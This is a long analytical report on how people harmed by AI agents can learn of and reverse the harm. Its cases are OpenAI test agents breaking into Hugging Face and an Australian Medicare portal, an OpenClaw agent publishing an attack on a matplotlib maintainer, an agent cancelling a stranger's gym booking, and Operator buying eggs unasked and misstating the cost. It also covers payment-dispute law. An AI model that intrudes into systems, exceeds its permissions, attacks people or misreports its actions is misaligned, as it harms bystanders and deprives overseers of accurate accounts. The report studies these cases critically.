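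The agency's own slowness caused some of this, but the choice of inbox probably made it worse. The inbox is for outsiders reporting possible flaws, so staff would naturally respond by testing the flaw. Because an intrusion had already happened, they first needed to ask OpenAI what the intruder had taken and whether it still had it. Services Australia took twelve days to ask. OpenAI had better routes than the inbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, earlier in September, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

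### What the files held

OpenAI said in the email that the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* adds that the non-public material included internal file names and aggregate statistics, such as totals that don't describe any individual. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

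A company's statement that it found no evidence of harm is weak on its own, since the company chose where to look. The statement has better support in this case, because the portal publishes statistics and, according to ITPro, doesn't contain individuals' private or financial data. The government also said it believed no personal information was involved, although its investigations were still under way. Nobody appears to have notified individual patients, and presumably there were none to notify. Albanese later described the hack itself as minor.

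The number of sites involved was less settled. At the start of October, Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows such incidents, counted four Australian government systems. A week later, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) referred to a notice from OpenAI about a sixth government site. OpenAI found each additional site as it continued to search its own records.

The same 84 days would have mattered far more if the server had held medical histories. Patients would have found out only after OpenAI and Services Australia, much as the car rental firms found out after Railway and PocketOS. Patients could not have known to watch for fraud, or for strangers who knew their diagnoses, until OpenAI and Services Australia had both finished their own checks.

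### Which effects anyone could reverse

A system's owner can end an intruder's access and restore altered machines. Hugging Face did both without help. Services Australia could delete the test file and fix the weakness only after someone had told it about them.

Nobody can reverse the reading of a file, so the reversal period for the Medicare statistics was zero. OpenAI's delay therefore made little or no difference to the statistics themselves.

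When agents copied Hugging Face's credentials, the company made the copies useless by revoking the credentials. This works only if the owner can replace the secret, which rules out medical histories, and learns of the theft before someone uses it. OpenAI reports that agents also copied some of the private evaluation data on Hugging Face into a public dataset. Hugging Face could take the dataset down, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, and a test is less useful once its contents are public.

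The weakness in the Medicare portal also stayed open while OpenAI was investigating. Services Australia's repair work was under way by 14 September, 88 days after the agent had got in. According to Head Topics, home affairs minister Tony Burke said that weaknesses used to be exploited about two and a half years after they were detected, and are now exploited after about 10 hours. Even if the new figure is much too low, 30 days was a long time for OpenAI to know of a weakness in a government server and not mention it. The government found no sign of a wider compromise, so the delay seems to have done little damage, though OpenAI could not have been sure of that in August.

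OpenAI's own records also contain copies, which only OpenAI can delete. An affected organisation might reasonably want OpenAI to wait, because those records are the best evidence of what OpenAI's agents did.

### A monitored company and an agency that relied on the operator

Hugging Face knew most of what it needed before OpenAI contacted it, and could check OpenAI's later statements against its own log. Services Australia could confirm that its portal had a weakness, but it seems to have learned how the agent used that weakness from OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had not searched its old test runs, or had not reported what it found, the agency might still not know.

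The agents at Hugging Face generated thousands of log entries in a few days, which gave its monitoring plenty of activity to detect. The agent at Services Australia read a few files early one morning and left. Hugging Face might have missed that too, so the difference between the cases can't be explained simply by a competent company and a careless agency. Hugging Face's list of improvements includes alerts that reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the agents had some extra time because it was the weekend.

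An affected party's own monitoring is probably least useful against quiet intrusions, so that is where the party depends most on the operator. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said at the October hearing that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. That may well be right, but an agency without its own records cannot check it.

As part of a government, Services Australia had more recourse than most organisations. Albanese complained to Altman in person, and a parliamentary committee asked OpenAI to appear and explain itself. A small business that received a similar email could have done little more than reply to it.

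### OpenAI's reasons and promises

ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". In its later apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company promised to set out what it knew and what it had changed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI explained that it had wanted to give the agencies a full account after finishing its investigation, and now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

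OpenAI had some reason to wait, since it was searching an enormous number of old runs and a false alarm to a foreign government would have caused trouble. But in July it had told Hugging Face and the public about that intrusion within about a day of making the connection, and labelled its findings preliminary. The obvious difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so people were looking for a culprit, while nobody was looking for the agent that had been in the Medicare portal. OpenAI's staff may have judged the Medicare case less urgent because the files were less sensitive, but the affected party was poorly placed to wait because it didn't know the agent had been there.

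Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the committee in Sydney on 6 October, 110 days after the intrusion. Altman had declined to attend. Kwon apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he told the committee OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, update them regularly, monitor its models more closely during training, and review its agents' testing back to November 2025. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI also promised to support the country's cyber defences and to create a task force with independent Australian members to work on better notification.

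The review of old tests may be the most useful of these measures. Immediate notice helps only with intrusions that OpenAI has found, and it took 54 days to find this one. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the company also promised to centralise its response to incidents, restrict its agents' internet access and monitor their reasoning more closely. If those measures work, they will also help it discover intrusions sooner. So far they are the company's own promises, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was keeping them.

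### What Australia has done since the hearing

On 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations (18, according to Head Topics) of a rapid government review. They include mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour by AI systems, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government will also set up a regulator that can impose penalties, and plans to introduce the legislation to parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they could still decide for themselves whether to report.

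OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. According to Head Topics, the agent broke no current law, and the Australian Federal Police said they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. The review also recommended considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

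Companies would have to report within a fixed time, but the government has not said how long. If the limit were three days from discovery, Services Australia would have heard by 14 August, 27 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the agent read the files. Companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which gives them a reason to report incidents they know about. It gives them much less reason to search their old test runs for others, because a company that never searches has nothing to report and so cannot miss the deadline.

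## An agent's published attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which changes go into the library's code, turned it down. The agent then looked him up and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of discrimination. Shambaugh knew about the post almost immediately, but six days passed before anyone admitted to running the agent, and that person didn't give a name. He had nobody to take his complaint to, whereas Australia's prime minister could take his about the Medicare intrusion to OpenAI's chief executive.

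### A routine rejection

Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh on why matplotlib's maintainers required a person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood it. The library has about 130 million downloads a month, and coding agents had been sending the maintainers a growing number of poor contributions.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software that deleted the Meta director's emails. It used the name MJ Rathbun and had an account on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share and discuss code. Willison (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent proposed a minor speed improvement in response to a request that the project had labelled a good first task. Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied on the same page with a link to a post about him on its blog.

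Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the post also accused him of hypocrisy. Wang and colleagues, who include the case in their study, point out that the agent's task was to contribute code, but it acted on "a named volunteer's public reputation".

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh used GitHub's activity records to reconstruct when the agent was active. It worked for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the post eight hours after it started.

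Shambaugh got prompt notice only because the agent put the link where he would see it. If it had only published the post, he might have found out months later from someone who had searched for his name. The link showed him what had happened, but he also needed to know who was responsible.

### Looking for the operator

Shambaugh asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. Its operator could stay anonymous but had to prove that they controlled it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

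The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward in mid-February and called the episode a "social experiment". Shambaugh published much of their statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up, but didn't explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards.

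Outsiders can't check most of this. The operator posted on the blog, which showed that they controlled it, but only they have the record of what they told the agent. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The agent's regular activity day and night supports the first explanation, as does how quickly it produced long posts with obvious factual errors. But the operator could message the agent throughout, and had an obvious reason to play down their own part.

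Even an honest operator might have struggled to explain the post. The agent took its personality from a text file that included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to push back against people who tried to intimidate it. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared or changed.

Shambaugh argues that the exact cause matters less than people think, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That seems right for the public, but for someone bringing a complaint, it matters whether the operator meant to harm him or was careless. An operator who ordered the post would have misused the agent, while an unprompted post would be closer to a robustness failure. In either case, Shambaugh had the same difficulty finding someone to hold responsible.

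### An apology while the post stayed up

The agent published an apology during the same 59 hours, but the original post stayed online. Shambaugh takes this as a sign that no person was supervising the blog.

The apology may have helped a little, since anyone who read it would have trusted the original post less. But a reviewer would also have checked the post against the discussion page and matplotlib's rule, and corrected or removed the false claims. The agent presumably had the access to make those changes, since it had uploaded the post. Nobody with authority over the agent had decided anything, and the operator says their only response to the criticism was that the agent "should act more professional".

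Outsiders could also object by commenting or suggesting changes on GitHub, where the blog's files were kept, but the agent was the one answering. In one exchange, it argued that its operator bore less responsibility because the advice to stop arguing with maintainers had come only after the incident. It also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that advice. Shambaugh calls the comment confused and doesn't rely on it much. The apology deserves as much caution as the PocketOS agent's confession.

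When a person apologizes, others can also hold them to the apology if they repeat the behavior. That is hard to do with an agent whose operator can replace its model or rewrite its instructions at any time.

### What removing the post would have changed

Deleting a post removes one copy of it, and people who saw only the accusation may never learn that it was withdrawn. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, exact restoration became impossible as soon as the first outsider read the post. Removing it early would still have limited the number of readers.

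The story had spread well beyond the blog by the time the operator came forward. Months later, Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* retold it. Most of this coverage supported Shambaugh, but each retelling also repeated that an agent had attacked him and why.

The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the incident in which its senior AI reporter had used AI to produce quotations that Shambaugh never said. Ars withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh then asked Ars to restore the article's text and state exactly why it had withdrawn it, because the withdrawal had led some readers to conclude wrongly that the story about the agent was false.

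The maintainer asked the operator to shut the agent down, but asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. Someone harmed by a post may need it as evidence, so putting a prominent correction at the top of the post would probably have served him better than deleting it.

Shambaugh's reputation seems mostly undamaged, so the case is weak evidence of lasting harm. He says his response worked, "for now", and credits much of that to preparation. He already knew how these agents behaved, had removed his personal information from data brokers, and was free to spend hours that day writing his side of the story. Many people would have had none of these advantages.

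### Defamation law, platform rules and the right to answer

People have attacked each other online under false names for decades. The established responses are to sue for defamation, ask the website to enforce its rules, or answer in public. Much of Shambaugh's trouble would have been the same if an anonymous person had written the post.

In the United States, a person can sue an unnamed defendant for defamation and ask a court to make the platform disclose what it knows about the account, but that may be only a disposable email address. Suing the platform rarely works, because American law largely protects websites from liability for what their users publish. The claimant also generally has to show that the defendant was at fault, which here would depend on what the operator told the agent and when the operator read the post. The operator holds the records of both. A court might also treat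 the accusation of prejudice as opinion, though the factual errors would be easier to challenge.

The objection's strongest point is about platform rules, because a platform can remove a post or suspend an account without knowing who is behind it. But if the platform doesn't know who the operator is, it can't easily stop them from opening another account. It will also struggle to judge whether an accusation is true, particularly if nobody will take responsibility for it and answer questions.

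A public answer doesn't require the operator's involvement, and it helped Shambaugh most. But he couldn't get a retraction from a credible source. He contrasts this with the Ars Technica error, where more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect. The two false accounts of him appeared within days of each other, but only the one with a known publisher led to a proper correction.

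So the existing remedies cover much of this harm, provided the victim is well prepared and attacks are rare. Agents make attacks less likely to stay rare, because they reduce the effort required. A person would need an evening to write 1,100 hostile words about a stranger, while this operator, by their own account, spent no time on the post.

### Identifiers that lead to someone

Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their operators liable, trace ownership and require platforms to enforce all this. Such a system would include Shi and DiFranzo's proposal to give each action an identifier that an outsider can quote.

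The crabby-rathbun account shows why an identifier isn't enough on its own to contest an agent's actions. The identifier was public and stable, and it linked nearly everything the agent did on GitHub. Shambaugh could quote it to anyone, but he had no one who could identify the person behind it and make that person reply.

A platform could fill this gap without publishing names by requiring a working contact for each agent's operator, passing complaints on, and suspending the agent if the operator didn't answer within, say, two days. Shambaugh would then have had either a reply or an inactive agent well before the sixth day. Keeping names private would also protect operators from harassment. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but withheld them because he didn't want a witch hunt.

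This would work best on careless operators. Someone who wants to harass people can give false details, or run an agent through an account that looks like a person's. Shambaugh also notes that open models already run on personal computers, where no AI company can enforce anything. For those agents, the platform where they publish is probably the only place to attach an identifier.

### A lost place on a waiting list

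In another OpenClaw case, the delegator was easy to identify, and the affected party apparently never knew of any reason to complain. The AI Incident Database dates the case (*Incident 1642*) to 30 April 2026. Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products, had asked his agent to book popular gym classes. He was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked whether he could move up.

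The agent found that it could cancel other members' places through the booking system, and it cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list. "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already," it told Bird, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. Bird asked it to put the person back. It answered that it could not, that the person would have to rejoin the list themselves, and that it should have been more careful.

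The gym or its software supplier could perhaps have restored the place by hand before the class. The agent's answer covered only what it could do itself. Similarly, the Replit agent had ruled out a rollback in its answer to Lemkin, but the rollback later worked. Bird then had the agent email the supplier about the security flaw, but IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* found nothing to suggest that anyone told the member why the place had gone. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird had written publicly that the agent could remove other members from waiting lists, but had not mentioned that it had removed one.

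Most of the evidence comes from Bird. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that many people online doubted the story because he sells AI products. The software supplier wouldn't discuss it, according to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*. The loss was small, and the member might not have got into the class anyway.

Still, the member had no connection to Bird, his agent or his request. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded to news reports of the case by advising people to keep a human involved in approving what agents do, particularly where other users may be affected. Such approval might well have prevented the cancellation, since Bird was alarmed when he learned of it. But this safeguard relies on the delegator to protect a stranger's place, and Bird stood to gain from taking it.

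Defamation law doesn't cover a lost booking, and the member could hardly have responded publicly to a cancellation they didn't know about. IBTimes UK adds that the relevant Australian computer offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Bird had only asked a question. An identifier on the cancellation would have helped only if the gym had first told the member about the cancellation. An automatic email could have confirmed each cancellation and given the member a way to object, and members who had cancelled for themselves could have ignored it.

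## Purchases and transfers made by an agent

Banks and card companies have handled disputed payments for decades, so someone whose agent spends money by mistake has a statement that shows the payment, a company to complain to and a legal deadline for its answer. But these protections often depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, and giving an agent access to an account may count as authorising whatever it buys.

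### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an early agent with its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." He writes in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) that he logged the agent in to grocery delivery services where he had saved his credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

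Operator bought eggs for $13.19, plus $18.24 in fees and a tip. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68 instead of $31.43, so Fowler's most reliable notice of the charge came from the card company.

When it launched Operator, OpenAI said the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order, Futurism reported. The company told Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" suggests his wasn't the only case.

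Fowler could first have asked Instacart to cancel, which would presumably have worked until someone picked up the eggs. Operator had paid a $3 priority fee, which probably left him less time. After delivery, he could have asked Instacart or OpenAI for a refund, or disputed the charge with his card issuer. Even if Instacart had taken the eggs back, much of the remaining $18.24 was for work that people had already done. His column doesn't mention a dispute or a refund, and many people wouldn't spend an hour pursuing $31.

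According to AARP, OpenAI's later agent asks for permission before making a purchase, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. The stricter rule for transfers makes sense because they are usually harder to reverse.

### One mistaken payment by three routes

Suppose a woman in the United States asks an agent to find out what a second-hand desk costs, but the agent buys one from a small shop for $500. She gets an alert about the payment the same day. The shop has done nothing wrong and is ready to deliver the desk.

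If the agent used her credit card, she can dispute the charge under *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The card issuer must receive her written objection within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. If the agent bought the desk on 1 March and the issuer sent the statement on 20 March, her objection must arrive by 19 May. The issuer then has two full billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to investigate and decide. In the meantime she doesn't have to pay the $500, and the issuer may not try to collect it or report her as late.

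These rules prevent the timing problem that could have caused the roofer to lose her photographs, because customers don't lose their chance of a reversal while the issuer decides. The issuer has little to gain from stalling, since it must generally credit the customer if it fails to follow the procedure, and it can't take back a credit after the deadline even if it finds evidence against the customer.

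She still needs grounds for the dispute. She could argue that the agent had no authority to use the card, or refuse delivery and say that she never accepted the desk. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) suggests that customers have more room to back out of a purchase because they can dispute goods they haven't accepted. But in the CFPB's example, the customer refuses goods because they don't comply with the contract, and this desk is exactly what the agent ordered. Refusing delivery would help her case but wouldn't guarantee that she wins.

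If the agent paid from her bank account, her bank decides the dispute. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication, she can object orally, and must do so within 60 days after the bank sends the statement. Regulation E, which covers most electronic transfers by consumers, gives the bank 10 business days to investigate, or generally up to 45 days if it provisionally credits her account. She is without the $500 until the bank credits it. If the bank finds no error, it can take the credit back, and she has to ask the shop for a refund. These rules don't cover wire transfers.

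The agent might instead have paid with a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold the value of a dollar. Once the network has confirmed such a payment, no bank can reverse it. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they generally do so in response to crimes or court orders, so they probably wouldn't do it over an unwanted desk. The buyer can ask the shop to refund the $500, or sue it.

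| Route | Deadline for objecting | Who decides | Who is short of the money meanwhile | Whether the money can come back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 60 days after the first statement showing the charge | The card issuer | The issuer or the shop, since she can withhold payment | Yes, if the issuer accepts her grounds |
| Bank transfer under Regulation E | 60 days after the statement | Her bank | She is, until any provisional credit | If the bank finds an error or the shop agrees to a refund |
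| Cryptocurrency | No standard deadline | The shop, or a court | She is | Only through a new payment |

A buyer may not have chosen the payment method herself. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that agents looking for lower prices may send payments through new crypto systems, which could cost merchants less than card networks do. An agent could then save her a few dollars on a desk by giving up her right to dispute the charge, and she may find this out only when she tries to get the money back.

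### When delegation counts as authorisation

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which limits what customers lose through unauthorised transfers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave her card or access code to, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Under an official comment, this exclusion covers a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed, so the customer is fully liable.

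Goodwin takes the same approach to AI agents, presuming that a customer who supplies her credentials for payments has authorised a transfer even if it goes beyond what she intended. The woman with the desk could then be worse off than if a thief had taken her money. Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* that a customer whose debit card is stolen can lose at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. If she waits longer, the limit is generally $500 until 60 days after the statement, and after that she can be liable for all further transfers that earlier notice would have prevented. If her own agent made the transfer, she could lose the whole $500 however quickly she called the bank. Calling would still protect her from later payments, because it would withdraw the agent's authority.

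The exclusion is reasonable for relatives, because the customer chose whom to trust and the bank saw only a valid code. When she uses an agent, the bank still sees only a valid code, but she has less to judge by. She may know that her brother is careless with money, but she can't inspect the agent. The company that built the agent is better placed to prevent its mistakes, yet the exclusion puts none of the loss on that company.

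It is also unclear whether the wording covers software. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so an agent can't be the "person" who received the access code. A bank could argue that the company running the agent received it, or that the agent was only a tool and the customer made the transfer herself. She would lose either way. Her best argument may be that she never gave the agent access for payments. Fowler, for example, logged Operator in so that it could compare prices, without thinking about the saved cards.

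Some lawyers for banks have the opposite worry. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may have to cover agents' mistakes, because Regulation E makes them responsible for "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. That rule would help a customer whose bank sent $5,000 when her agent had asked for $500. It seems harder to apply when the bank did exactly what the agent asked and the mistake was in the request.

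For credit cards, the test is broader still because it includes implied and apparent authority as well as actual authority. Apparent authority exists when a customer's conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone is allowed to act for her. Saving a card in an account and logging an agent in could create apparent authority, depending on state law. Card networks also promise that customers won't pay for unauthorised transactions, but it is just as hard to tell which transactions count as unauthorised under that promise.

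Customers in the UK have more time to object. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, they must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay and within 13 months, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. EU law sets the same 13-month limit. But a payment counts as authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank, so the longer limit doesn't help a customer whose agent had valid permission.

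Other European rules may be more useful. Banks must usually verify an online payment with two separate factors, such as a password and the customer's phone. This works as a checkpoint if the agent can't complete the verification alone, though small purchases are often exempt. Online shoppers can also generally cancel an order for goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. That right doesn't depend on who authorised the order, so the woman could send the desk back, probably at her own expense. The right excludes food that spoils quickly, so it probably wouldn't have helped with Fowler's eggs.

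### Mistakes made with an electronic agent

US law has an older rule for mistakes made with machines. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effect of an order or other electronic record that she sent by mistake to someone else's automated system. The text and official comments from the Uniform Law Commission (2020) set these conditions:

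- The individual made the error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as a shop's ordering system.
- That system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, she promptly tells the other party about it and says that she did not intend to be bound.
- She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the other party asks her to.
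- She has not used what she received or benefited from it.

A shop can't exclude this right in its contract, but the rule doesn't apply if the shop shows the customer a confirmation screen. According to the comments, the rule is meant to give businesses a reason to build in a chance to catch mistakes.

The rule would help someone who typed 1,000 instead of 100 and had no chance to check. It probably doesn't cover errors by the customer's own agent. Under section 9 of the Act, what a person's electronic agent does counts as that person's own act, so the woman could argue that her agent's error was hers too. But the comments limit this part of section 10 to human error. In one example, a buyer orders 100 items and the buyer's own computer system changes the number to 1,000. The comments class this as a "change" rather than an error by the buyer. The Act can therefore hold her to her agent's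 order without giving her the right she would have had if she had made the mistake herself.

Even on the wider reading, she would often fail because of the confirmation screen. The screen is meant to make a person stop and look, but an agent can click through it. For example, Operator went through Instacart's checkout page and completed the purchase.

The states' versions leave a little room for argument. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* follows the model's wording, which requires that the individual made the error. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 719.270 Effect of change or error* omits the words "by the individual", so a customer there could argue that her agent's mistake qualifies. The Maine Legislature's version refers to the electronic agent "of a person" instead of "another person", which might let a customer count her own agent as the electronic agent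 she was dealing with. These may be only drafting differences, and relying on them would be risky for a customer.

The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts to interpret "electronic agent" accordingly. If section 10 doesn't apply, the general law of mistake still does, but using it may mean going to court over a purchase as small as a desk.

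### What payment companies and regulators have changed

Section 10 also applies to buyers and sellers who have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. If only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. The comments say the rule covers errors by machines as well as people, so it could help someone whose agent made one.

Payment companies have been developing procedures that might qualify. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records, called mandates, of what the customer asked for and what the agent is about to buy. If the woman's mandate covered only a search for prices, and the shop had agreed to check mandates but didn't, she would have a good argument under section 10. Even without that rule, the mandate would be evidence of her instructions.

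Other systems mostly identify who is acting. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), Mastercard's Agent Tokens link a particular agent to a customer's account and to the permissions the customer gave it. Web Bot Auth, from the internet company Cloudflare, lets a shop confirm that a visiting program comes from a known platform. In *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues describe similar work for ordinary money and cryptocurrency.

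These systems should make it easier to find the responsible party, which took Shambaugh six days and still didn't give him a name. But they could weaken a customer's case. A token showing that she allowed the agent to spend up to $600 is good evidence that she authorised the $500 desk, even if the agent misunderstood which desk she wanted. The mandate helps her only if it records her request in enough detail to show the mistake, and people often delegate shopping to avoid specifying details.

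Regulators had changed much less. The Consumer Bankers Association wrote in January 2026 that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents' payments. It thought new laws were unlikely soon and perhaps unnecessary, and suggested that the industry write its own network rules. Its member banks have an interest in that approach, but private rules already give cardholders more protection than federal law requires. At a congressional hearing, however, a representative of the Bank Policy Institute, another banking group, urged Congress and regulators to consider what happens when an agent makes a payment it wasn't authorised to make, according to an exchange published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster.

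Chargeflow (2026), which sells dispute-handling software, still found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents in November. It also lists a UK Treasury consultation on agents' payments. Until regulators or courts settle what counts as authorisation, banks will have to decide each dispute under rules written for people.

Banks may have many disputes to decide. The Consumer Bankers Association expects customers' inquiries to grow in proportion to the number of transactions. Kelvin Chen, its head of policy, told American Banker that people could lose all their funds and not know "how to get the relief". Legal deadlines should keep the backlog of credit card disputes from growing without limit, but an issuer under pressure could meet them by deciding carelessly, in either side's favour.

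### What a reversal does to the shop

If the woman wins her card dispute, the issuer will usually recover the $500 through a chargeback, in which it takes the money back from the shop's bank, which then takes it from the shop. The shop gets its desk back if she returns it, but it may have paid for delivery and turned away another buyer. The shop is also an affected party, and it had no reason to doubt an order from a valid account with a valid card.

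The shop can contest the chargeback, but it lacks evidence, as customers do elsewhere. Its records show what the agent ordered, while the customer and the agent's supplier hold the record of what she asked for. A dishonest customer who regretted buying the desk could blame her agent, and the shop would struggle to disprove her claim. Chargebacks911 (2026) warns that Visa, Mastercard and American Express have moved to enable payments by agents before anyone has built the systems to handle disputes over them. The company sells chargeback prevention, so it benefits from merchants' alarm, but a shop does need some way to see the customer's original instruction.

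A shop could protect itself by blocking agents, but it would lose customers who use them honestly. It could also require a person to confirm each purchase above a certain amount. Confirming the purchase of a desk would be less trouble than disputing it later, but the same step for a dozen eggs might remove much of the reason for using an agent.

A card issuer or shop may have to repay a customer for an agent's financial mistake, so Lichtenberg's (2026) claim in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that nobody currently has to is too strong for card purchases. The dispute procedures don't require the company that supplied the agent to take part or pay. The customer or the shop would have to pursue that company separately, and its terms of service may limit what they can recover.

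In Lichtenberg's example, a person asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, but the agent makes a bet with borrowed money and loses it all. Reversing the bet would take the winnings from the other party, who may have done nothing wrong. Section 10 wouldn't help even if a human had made the error, because its comments rule out undoing a transaction when what the person received has since changed in value. Stock exchanges have rules for cancelling mistaken trades, with far shorter deadlines than a card issuer's 60 days.

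## Cancelling automated trades on stock exchanges

A US broker who wants a stock exchange to cancel a mistaken trade usually has 30 minutes to ask. Share trading probably has the longest experience of any field in reversing actions that computers take faster than people can respond. Most of the programs involved followed fixed rules, such as splitting a large order into small ones, rather than choosing their own steps towards a goal as today's AI agents do. But they could commit a firm to millions of dollars of trades before anyone noticed, and the party on the other side of each trade had usually done nothing wrong.

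### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 20 minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities, traces the crash to an already nervous market and one large automated sale. A mutual fund company was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster into a market with few real buyers.

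Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, gave Congress the figures for the Dow Jones index of large companies five days later. Combined with the regulators' report, they give this sequence:

| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling |
| 2:42 pm | The Dow is about 3.9% below the previous day's close |
| 2:45 pm | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading in the contract for five seconds |
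| 2:47 pm | The Dow reaches its low, 9.16% down, then regains 543 points in about a minute and a half |
| 3:00 pm | The Dow is 4.26% down |
| About 4:00 pm | The exchanges agree which trades to cancel |

Some shares fell much further than the index. Schapiro (2010) explained in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that many investors had left stop-loss orders with their brokers, which tell the broker to sell at whatever price is available once a share falls to a set level. When the ordinary buyers had gone, the only offers to buy were placeholders that dealers had entered at prices like one cent and never expected anyone to accept. The stop-loss orders were carried out at those prices. Schapiro thought a person would probably have stopped the sales, while the automated systems followed their instructions regardless of the outcome.

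After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the exchanges cancelled every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at a price at least 60% away from the share's last price at or before 2:40. According to the regulators' final report, this covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, at prices from a penny to $100,000. The exchanges needed only the times and prices of the trades, so nobody had to prove who had caused the crash. SEC chair Mary Schapiro still couldn't name a cause on 11 May, and the regulators didn't publish their report until the end of September.

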